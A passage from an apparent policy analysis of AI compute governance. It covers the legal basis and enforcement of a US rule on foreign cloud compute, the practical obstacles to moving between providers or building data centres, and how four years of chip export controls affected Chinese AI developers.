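The largest gap is compute inside the United States. The National Law Review concludes that the new section doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents compute in an American data centre, because the chips there have never been exported. If the only aim were to deny compute to Chinese developers, it would make sense to restrict a data centre in Texas as well as one in Malaysia. The probable reason the rule doesn't is that the law BIS is using gives it power over exports.

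### Whether BIS has the authority

That law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, clearly lets BIS control the shipment of chips, but WilmerHale doubts that it covers everything in the new rule. The rule departs from advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

Neither point is conclusive. An agency can change its interpretation of a law, and it can ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. BIS has also tied its new requirements to hardware wherever it could. According to Legal 500, the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing but does not abolish it.

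BIS's claim about past rentals is harder to defend. The agency now says the 2023 requirement for chips exported "for" a Chinese company already covered some rentals, and it encourages companies that may have broken the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Data-centre operators who relied on the agency's published advice would have a reasonable complaint if it now prosecuted them.

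If a court ruled against BIS, the result would depend on which part of the rule it rejected. Licences for new shipments to foreign data centres seem the safest part, since they concern the physical export of goods. Treating a change of customer as a "transfer" looks more vulnerable. If the court rejected that part, a provider could keep serving restricted companies on the chips it already had but might not be able to get more to serve them.

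### Limits of enforcement

BIS depends heavily on private companies to collect its evidence. Most of the data centres are abroad, and their operators learn about ownership largely from documents that customers supply. A chip seller then has to judge the quality of checks that another company made in another country. Operators also earn money from the customers they are supposed to check, which gives them a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

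However, BIS can refuse a provider new chips, which is a serious threat to almost any large cloud company because there are few alternatives to American chip designers. This power also partly addresses a concern of Heim and colleagues, who argued that oversight of providers would fail if AI work moved to countries with looser rules. The November rule applies to covered chips in any foreign country, regardless of local law. Legal 500 reports that BIS is also pursuing penalties, such as import restrictions, against countries and companies that evade the rule. But a government that resents this approach may be less willing to help with inspections or share records, which BIS would need to check what operators report.

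The rule limits access to TPP but doesn't give a detailed method for measuring it. Measurement is difficult in practice because a cloud provider shares its machines among many customers and moves work between sites, so the TPP that one customer can access may change from day to day. Operators will probably get different results until BIS provides a method.

### What would carry over to domestic developers

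A rule for American developers who rent compute in the United States would need a different legal basis, because no export takes place. Much of the rule could otherwise stay the same. Providers could count compute across linked sites, identify the owners of their customers, and report changes of use. The presumption against companies that fail to provide information would also work domestically. Heim and colleagues proposed extending record keeping to domestic customers whose use reaches frontier scale.

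Under the November rule, providers mainly have to establish who the customer is and how much compute it gets. The headquarters test would not work in a safety rule for OpenAI or Anthropic, which would need a different test, such as whether the developer has a licence or how large its training run is. Checking a licence is easy, but enforcing a cap on training runs is harder because the provider has to separate training from other work and count FLOP over the whole run. If a developer uses several providers, as Anthropic does, each provider sees only part of its activity, and an authority would have to combine their records.

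A domestic rule would also need a higher threshold. Renting 758 H100s for a year costs roughly $10 million to $20 million at the prices above, which many companies with no plans to build a frontier model can afford. Heim and colleagues had in mind customers with workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, a much smaller group that is easier to supervise closely.

Finally, lawmakers would have to decide whether to include companies that use their own chips. The November rule places duties on whoever possesses the hardware, and a domestic law could do the same. A law that covered only rentals would affect OpenAI and Anthropic far more than Google and Meta.

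## Moving to another provider or building a data centre

A developer that loses its main cloud provider has to find available chips elsewhere, sign a contract, copy over its data and models, adapt its software if the new chips are a different make, restart its training runs and restore service to its users. Some of these steps take hours, but finding the chips can take years and was probably the hardest part of a move in 2026.

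### How much capacity is free

Renting compute used to be quick. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that in 2025, developers who needed less than $30 million of compute faced almost no delay. That much compute was enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP.

A shortage in early 2026 made it harder to move to another provider. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, on-demand rental of every type of GPU had sold out. When the firm looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to start running before August or September. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

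SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, so it may have an interest in making chips sound scarce. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described a similar shortage in October. The Hans India's *AWS capacity sold out for 2026, much of 2027 already booked* quotes him as saying that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and a good part of it for 2028. Amazon reserves some machines for on-demand customers, but InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers were struggling to get ordinary on-demand machines from AWS, and that other providers had similar problems.

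Posted prices are a poor guide to what compute a developer can get. SemiAnalysis explains that providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so a price can stay the same for months while no machines are available.

Long contracts are one reason for the shortage. AI developers often rent capacity in blocks of 50 or 100 megawatts for four or five years, and 100 megawatts is enough for about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. They have also been renewing contracts for older chips, so fewer H100s return to the market.

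Memory is another constraint. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types had reached four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that Micron had already contracted more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027.

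Data-centre space is also scarce. Cawley's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026) reports that AI companies take new space as soon as builders finish it. By mid-2026, SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* described financing as one of the biggest obstacles to expansion for cloud companies.

The shortage may not last. Fakti also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from the same few developers. If he is right, there could be spare chips in a few years, but that would be too late for a developer that lost its provider in late 2026.

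### Getting a large block of chips quickly

Moving to another provider can be fast when the chips are already running, as Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would have more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 within a month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that, under the contract, capacity would build up during May and June at a reduced fee. Google's rental from SpaceX took longer. A filing quoted in robonomics's *SpaceX* dates the agreement to 5 June and the full fee to October, almost four months later.

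These chips were available because SpaceX had built more than it needed. It was moving its own training to Colossus 2, and its share prospectus described the Anthropic deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic would have needed nearly four more sites the size of Colossus 1 to replace everything it had at Amazon's sites in June 2026, and probably very few owners had even one to spare.

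Most large contracts deliver capacity much later. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts includes nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, while its 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom only starts to deliver in 2027.

Capacity that a developer secures quickly may also be easy to lose. Either side can end the Anthropic–SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, although payments are scheduled to run until May 2029. According to ekavc's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, Elon Musk has described the agreement as a 180-day lease with a rolling right to cancel.

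### Copying the data and the model

Copying a model is fast. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives 10 gigabits per second as the speed of a business internet connection. Llama 4 Behemoth, a Meta model with 2 trillion parameters, takes up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so copying it at that speed would take 53 minutes.

To resume training, the developer needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the whole state of the run. With common training methods, it is about seven times as large as the parameters, so copying it would take around six hours. The 30 trillion tokens of training data, at roughly four bytes each, would take just over a day. Video, user records and the results of old experiments can be much larger, and each petabyte (1,000 terabytes) would take nine days. Large developers have faster connections than these estimates assume, so the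 network shouldn't delay them for long.

Access to the developer's files could be a bigger problem than the speed of the connection, because the old provider might close the account before the developer has copied them. A developer can protect itself cheaply by keeping its latest checkpoints with a second provider. A regulator that wanted an orderly move could also require providers to give developers access to their storage for some weeks after cutting off their access to chips.

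### Adapting software to other chips

A developer that moves from one cluster of Nvidia GPUs to another can keep most of its software. Moving to Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's GPUs takes more work.

Developers write most of their model code in general frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX, which can translate the same code for different chips. But engineers often write kernels, small programs tuned to one type of chip, for the operations that take the most time. Kernels for Nvidia GPUs usually use Nvidia's programming system, CUDA. AMD's system is deliberately similar, and AMD provides tools that convert much of the CUDA code. TPUs and Trainium are organised differently from GPUs, so engineers have to rewrite these kernels or rely on the chip maker's compiler, which translates the model into instructions for the chip.

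The developer must also work out a new way to divide the model among the chips, because the new chips have different memory and different links between them. It then has to check that the results match those from the old chips, because different chips round numbers differently and a small error in a kernel can damage a training run without stopping it. Inference is usually easier to move than training because it needs only the forward pass, and engineers can compare the outputs directly with those from the old chips.

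Software ported to new chips may work but run slowly. If a developer achieved 35% utilisation on its old chips and gets only 20% on new ones with the same peak speed, it needs 75% more chips to finish in the same time. In a shortage, getting those extra chips could be harder than fixing the software.

Large developers have managed to use several kinds of chip. Anthropic uses its three kinds for training as well as inference, and Fakti reports that AMD's Helios systems are running work for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. These examples don't show how long it takes, or how much it costs, to adapt software to a new kind of chip. These companies also have many specialist engineers, who could do that work while the existing chips kept running. A smaller developer that had to do it after a cut-off would probably find it much harder.

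### Restarting training and restoring service

After a move, a training run can continue from its last checkpoint, so the developer loses only the work done since then. The run may still finish much later if the new cluster is smaller. For example, if a developer is halfway through a 100-day run and can get only half as many chips, the second half takes 100 days instead of 50, not counting the move itself.

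Service to users is easier to restore in stages, because each request is a separate job and different sites can handle different requests. A developer short of chips can also ration its service. Anthropic did this in early 2026, when its usage and revenue were growing at an annual rate of 80 times rather than the 10 times it had planned for. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's usage limits frustrated customers. On the day it announced the SpaceX deal, Anthropic doubled one of the main limits for paying users of its programming tool.

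Anthropic notes that banks, hospitals and governments increasingly need their data to stay in their own region, so a developer may be unable to serve them with spare chips on another continent.

### Building a data centre

A developer that can't rent enough compute can try to build its own data centre. xAI did so for Grok 3, which it released in 2025. Epoch AI reports that xAI had tried to work with Oracle's cloud but decided it could train the model sooner on its own chips. It built the original Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

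Very few projects have come close to that speed:

| Site or group of sites | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Construction of the first cluster | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Development to 200 megawatts | 6 months |
| OpenAI's Stargate site, Abilene, Texas | First phase, 147 megawatts | 13 months |
| Large American sites with on-site power | Average time to first operation | 13 months |
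| Large American sites on grid power | Average time to first operation | 25 months |
| Large American sites | Start of construction to 1 gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years |

The Colossus 2 figure comes from Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, which compares it with about 15 months for sites built by firms such as Oracle and Crusoe. SpaceX claims 91 days for Colossus 2, apparently counting only until the first part came online. The Abilene figure and the two averages are from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the range for 1 gigawatt is from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

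Build times also vary by country. For a typical 100-megawatt project, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 22 months to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 40 in South Korea. Reaching full capacity takes another year. They had fewer projects to compare outside the United States, so they are less confident in those estimates.

**Power** usually determines how long a project takes. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that construction takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, while the average wait for power is four years. Sites that have opened took less time than that, probably because their developers chose places where power was available or generated their own. On-site gas generators saved about a year in the averages above. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect future projects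 to take longer, and assume 18 months with on-site power and 30 months without it in their model.

**Permits** can delay or stop a project. Colossus 1 ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits, but most companies could not count on being able to do that. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes local opposition to a planned site in Michigan and a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio. Using an existing building can save time, and SpaceX credits its 122-day build to reusing a factory.

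**Cooling and installation** come near the end of construction. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, during which workers fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If cooling equipment or power is late, operation starts later.

Chips also take time to arrive. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of GPUs took about half a year. By early 2026, SemiAnalysis considered chip production the main limit on new AI compute, so a developer with a finished building might still have had to wait for chips.

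Builders' schedules also slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio would reach 1 gigawatt of total power in May 2026. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the site's computing equipment at 676 megawatts. Adding the usual 30% for cooling and other needs gives a total of about 880 megawatts, so the site was probably still below 1 gigawatt six months after the forecast date.

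Building a large data centre would cost too much for most developers. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The New Carlisle campus had grown to 1,037 megawatts, so a copy would cost about $46 billion. Anthropic has announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres with Fluidstack, so the largest developers can consider projects of this size. But they have to start years before they need the chips.

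### Joining several sites into one

A few hundred megawatts of power are easier to find in one place than gigawatts. A company can therefore build several medium-sized sites and connect them with its own fibre-optic cable to train one model.

The usual way to train a model across several sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch of training text. The sites then combine their corrections to the model, update their copies and start on the next batch. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

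Epoch AI calculated whether this could work at 10 gigawatts. Its hypothetical network has 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens:

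6 × (4 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^15) = 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP

That is about 100 times as much as Grok 4 took, and the network could do it in around 100 days at 30% utilisation.

The difficulty is that the sites have to exchange corrections after every batch. Epoch AI estimates that the largest useful batch for this run is 1.1 billion tokens. The run therefore needs about 1.8 million batches, and each can take no more than 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows about 5% of that time, or 250 milliseconds, for the exchange.

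Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending 16 bits for each of the 72 trillion parameters takes about another 190 milliseconds if neighbouring sites have a link of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second. The total of about 220 milliseconds is within the limit. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five extra days.

A link of that speed would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost only $410 million, of which $290 million is for fibre and $120 million for switches. The data-centre buildings would cost about $90 billion and the servers another $150 billion.

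This is a calculation, and no company has trained a model on such a network. More links mean more points of failure, and cables that cross state lines need many permits. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single sites while they can find the power for them. But Microsoft already plans to connect its large AI data centres in different regions for training.

A developer that had lost its provider could use the same method on a smaller scale. At Epoch AI's prices, linking two sites 1,000 kilometres apart would cost about $60 million for fibre and $10 million for switches. The developer would still have to find the chips, and would need to own the sites or have their owners' cooperation. Splitting a cluster might not avoid a legal limit either, because the November rule counts sites that work together as one.

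### Losing one provider or a whole country

If a restriction covers only one provider, the developer can look for chips at all the others. The chips it gives up go to another customer, and if that customer would otherwise have rented from a different provider, that provider has more chips left for the developer. Existing contracts slow this reshuffling but don't prevent it.

The developer mostly loses time, but during that time it falls behind rivals that are growing. If a developer and a rival started with equal compute, and the rival's grew as fast as OpenAI's did in 2025 while the developer's stayed the same, the developer would have about 60% of the rival's compute after four months. It would have 5% after two years, though few companies could keep growing that fast for so long.

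A restriction on every provider in a country can leave a developer with nowhere to move if that country hosts enough of the world's compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5%. A developer shut out of every data centre in the European Union could rent elsewhere, but one shut out of every American data centre would have to compete for the remaining compute, roughly a quarter of the world's total.

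The quarter of AI computing power outside the United States would be far too small to absorb the leading developers without displacing many other users. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, roughly 4 million were outside the country. OpenAI and Anthropic together used computing power equal to nearly three quarters of that 4 million. The 4 million also includes chips in China, which an American developer could hardly count on using. Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

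Many of the foreign sites belong to American companies, so the United States could extend a restriction to them. It could also refuse export licences for chips going to a new site abroad.

If the rule covered only rented compute, a developer could still build its own data centre in the same country. If it had tens of billions of dollars and could buy the chips, it could return to large-scale work after about two years, or perhaps one year if it generated its own power. Building in the same country would no longer help if the rule also applied to companies that own their data centres.

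## What chip export controls did to Chinese developers

A developer that builds its own data centre still needs chips, and since October 2022 American export controls have limited which chips Chinese companies can buy. These controls are the longest test so far of how restricting hardware affects AI development. They are an imperfect guide to the effects of a rule on cloud providers, because they apply to a whole country whose government is trying to replace the restricted chips with domestic ones. But four years is long enough to see what substitutes developers found, how much compute they got and how good their models were.

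### Four years of changing rules

The first controls barred sales to China of the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, and its successor, the H100. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had the same peak speed as the originals but slower links between chips. Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, though engineers can partly work around this. So for another year Chinese companies could legally buy chips with almost the same raw speed as before.

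In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, is much slower than an H100, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. The United States allowed them again in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports.

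In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, conditions that followed in January capped shipments to China at half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and imposed a 25% tariff on them en route. The Chinese government again limited imports. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) said that China had received no H200s as of April. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

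Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That would be about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. On 17 November the company said it had stopped these shipments. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell China its two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

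### Where China's chips came from

In the first year of the controls, Chinese developers relied on A100s they already had and on new A800s and H800s. Smuggling was probably small at that point. The mix then changed:

| Year | Permitted Nvidia chips | Chinese chips | Diverted chips (median estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 1 million, mostly reduced models | 200,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs | 159,000 H100-equivalents |
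| 2025 | H20s until April | 1.65 million, including about 800,000 Ascends | 480,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2026 | H200s, in limited numbers | About 1.5 million Ascends expected, plus other makes | Not known |

The 2024 figures for permitted and Chinese chips come from Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and the 2025 total for Chinese makers comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Counting chips gives too much weight to slow ones. A diverted H100 is nearly seven times as fast as an H20, so diverted chips made up a larger share of China's compute than of its chips.

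Based on Epoch AI's figures, China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. The median estimate for diverted chips adds 660,000, about a third of the resulting total of 1.9 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher total of 2.7 million, partly because it includes compute that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers. A second ChinaTalk analyst arrived at 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI workloads would need. The two analysts didn't share their results beforehand, but the second admits that his method involves a lot of guessing.

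TrendForce's *China High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that Chinese chips would make up nearly 90% of high-end AI chip sales in China that year. The market had lost most of its main supplier's chips, so we can't tell from that share whether China had enough compute.

### How solid the diversion estimates are

Epoch AI found allegations in court cases and news investigations that, in total, about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Two cases account for almost 90% of that.

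The larger case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder and others over an alleged scheme to send China $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The charges have not yet been proven.

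In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. Nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Cases with firmer evidence are much smaller. One that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, documented 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, or enough to buy about 540 H100s.

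Epoch AI extrapolates from the known cases to a total by guessing what share of diverted chips investigators and journalists detected. It assumes about a quarter, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%, which gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. A separate calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by their typical sales and gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have come from illegally imported chips.

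Other estimates are lower but compatible. The think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips, or about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, though it thought the share could be from 1% to 40%.

### Why China can't simply make more chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of 1 to 2% of American output. Production depends on how many working processors Huawei's manufacturer can make and how much fast memory Huawei can get. Software affects how much of the chips' speed developers can use.

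SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It uses older machines and prints each fine layer in several steps. This is slower and more likely to cause defects, which lower the **yield**, the share of dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that work. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

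A bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, then:

share of working dies = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 45% of 400 mm² dies. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would produce nearly three times as many good ones. Huawei made almost exactly this reduction in die size between the 910C, its best chip of 2025, and the new Ascend 950, probably to improve yield. But a smaller die has less room for computing circuits, and the 950 is only about half as fast as an H100.

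**High-bandwidth memory** (HBM) is the tightest limit in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascends, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production that year depends on several sources of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
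|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips therefore have no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of inference, when the model reads the user's prompt, because that stage needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

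If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI also estimates that, under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories in 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028. Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, don't add much in the short run, because they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026. CXMT is China's largest memory maker.

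**Software** limits what developers can do with Huawei's Ascend chips. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. This problem may shrink with time, because developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to use CANN, and the faults they find help Huawei improve it.

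The estimates for 2025 also overstate how independent Huawei was. A teardown of a 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Much of what counted as Chinese production that year therefore also used up stocks of foreign parts.

### Which models Chinese companies trained on Chinese chips

Chinese chips have become common in inference. In 2025, DeepSeek still served most of its output on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Huawei's Ascend systems could run DeepSeek's V4 model from the day of its release in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek's own service uses them.

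Training on Chinese chips seems to be rarer. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published evidence that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips to create V4. His method relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training. Their arrangement depends on how many processing units the GPU has, which differs between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Some of the numbers hardly change in training, so anyone with the finished model can compare them with the numbers each type of chip generates. For a smaller version of V4, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers DePue tested, and a Hopper H100 could not reproduce them.

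DePue found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that the latest models he examined from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun had traces of Hopper chips instead. The method identifies only the chips that set a model's starting numbers, and a developer could do the rest of the training on other chips. It also doesn't show where the chips were. Mahadik's *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* points out that Chinese companies could have rented them in countries such as Malaysia. No outside group has fully repeated the tests.

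A few companies report training on other chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips, and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips for its next flagship models. These are company statements and press reports, and after the failed R2 run it makes sense to wait for the finished models before relying on these claims.

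### How far behind Chinese models are

Two common measures of model quality differ somewhat on how Chinese models compare with American ones. One is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026), Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months.

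Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* compared American and Chinese models using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. But people on the site mostly ask everyday questions, which many models can answer well, so the gap could be larger on difficult work. Both analyses also predate the models of spring 2026.

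A constant seven-month lag can also hide a growing gap in ability if the leading models are improving faster than before.

The gap looks much larger when measured in compute. xAI's Grok 4 took about 125 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-R1, which was released six months earlier. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting diverted chips, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

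China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lack of compute is one possible reason, since a company can't sell more of a service than its chips can run. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because its servers were nearly at capacity.

### Whether the controls worked

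People who think the controls failed point out that after four years of restrictions, Chinese developers' models were still less than a year behind on average on Epoch AI's index. The developers had also learned to do more with less compute. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, describes how Chinese companies responded to export restrictions by innovating. Nvidia argued that keeping American chips out of China would help its Chinese competitors, and Huawei did expect its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that by late 2025 American officials seem to have been persuaded that selling H200s could slow China's move to its own chips.

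Supporters of the controls point to the weakness of China's chips. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Feith, urging Congress to tighten them, said that Nvidia's best chips were already five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He also noted that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had described the shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint. The shortage grew in 2026. According to a state research academy cited in Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China's AI Chip Boom* (2026), Chinese demand for AI compute rose 417% in the year to the first quarter, while supply rose 128%. If the two were equal at the start of that year, demand was more than twice supply by the end.

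These claims are compatible, because a country can have good models and too little compute. Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute, so a company that is short of chips can still gather enough to train one strong model. The controls seem to have done little to stop Chinese developers from training useful models, but they probably limited how many experiments those developers could run and how many people they could serve.

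It is harder to say how much of the shortage the controls caused, because nobody can observe what China would have bought without them. Chinese developers had less money than American ones anyway, and Chan, in testimony to a House committee, attributes their focus on efficiency to scarce capital and government priorities as well as scarce compute. American developers, who faced no export controls, also ran short of chips in 2026. Supply in China more than doubled in the year that Caixin describes, so rapid growth in demand caused much of the shortage.

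The Chinese government's own import limits also contributed to the shortage. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had about two thirds of the computing power that Huawei was expected to produce in 2026. The United States had approved their sale, so US controls weren't keeping them out of the mainland at that point. But the controls may have contributed indirectly to this part of the shortage, because China's government might have been less eager to replace Nvidia if the United States had not already cut off supplies several times.

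Feith disputes the claim that the controls created China's chip industry, arguing that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable controls, and that its drive for self-sufficiency in chips is older than the restrictions. That is a fair point about the government's aims, but it doesn't show that Alibaba and Tencent would have ordered as many Huawei Ascend chips if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted. In 2024 they were still buying Nvidia chips in large numbers.

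Good Chinese models are also weaker evidence against the controls than they appear, because developers used diverted chips and rented compute abroad. Diverted chips may have supplied about a third of the compute in China. If DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their 2026 models on Blackwells, those models show what developers can do when restricted chips still reach them, but are much weaker evidence of what they could do with only permitted and Chinese chips.

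Developers can also get help from distillation, which means sending a large number of questions to a stronger model and training their own model on the answers. This can transfer some abilities with much less compute than it took to develop them. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, but there is no good estimate of how much it improved their models. To the extent that it did, the seven-month lag understates the effect of having less compute. This method works best for developers that are behind, since distillation requires a better model to copy.

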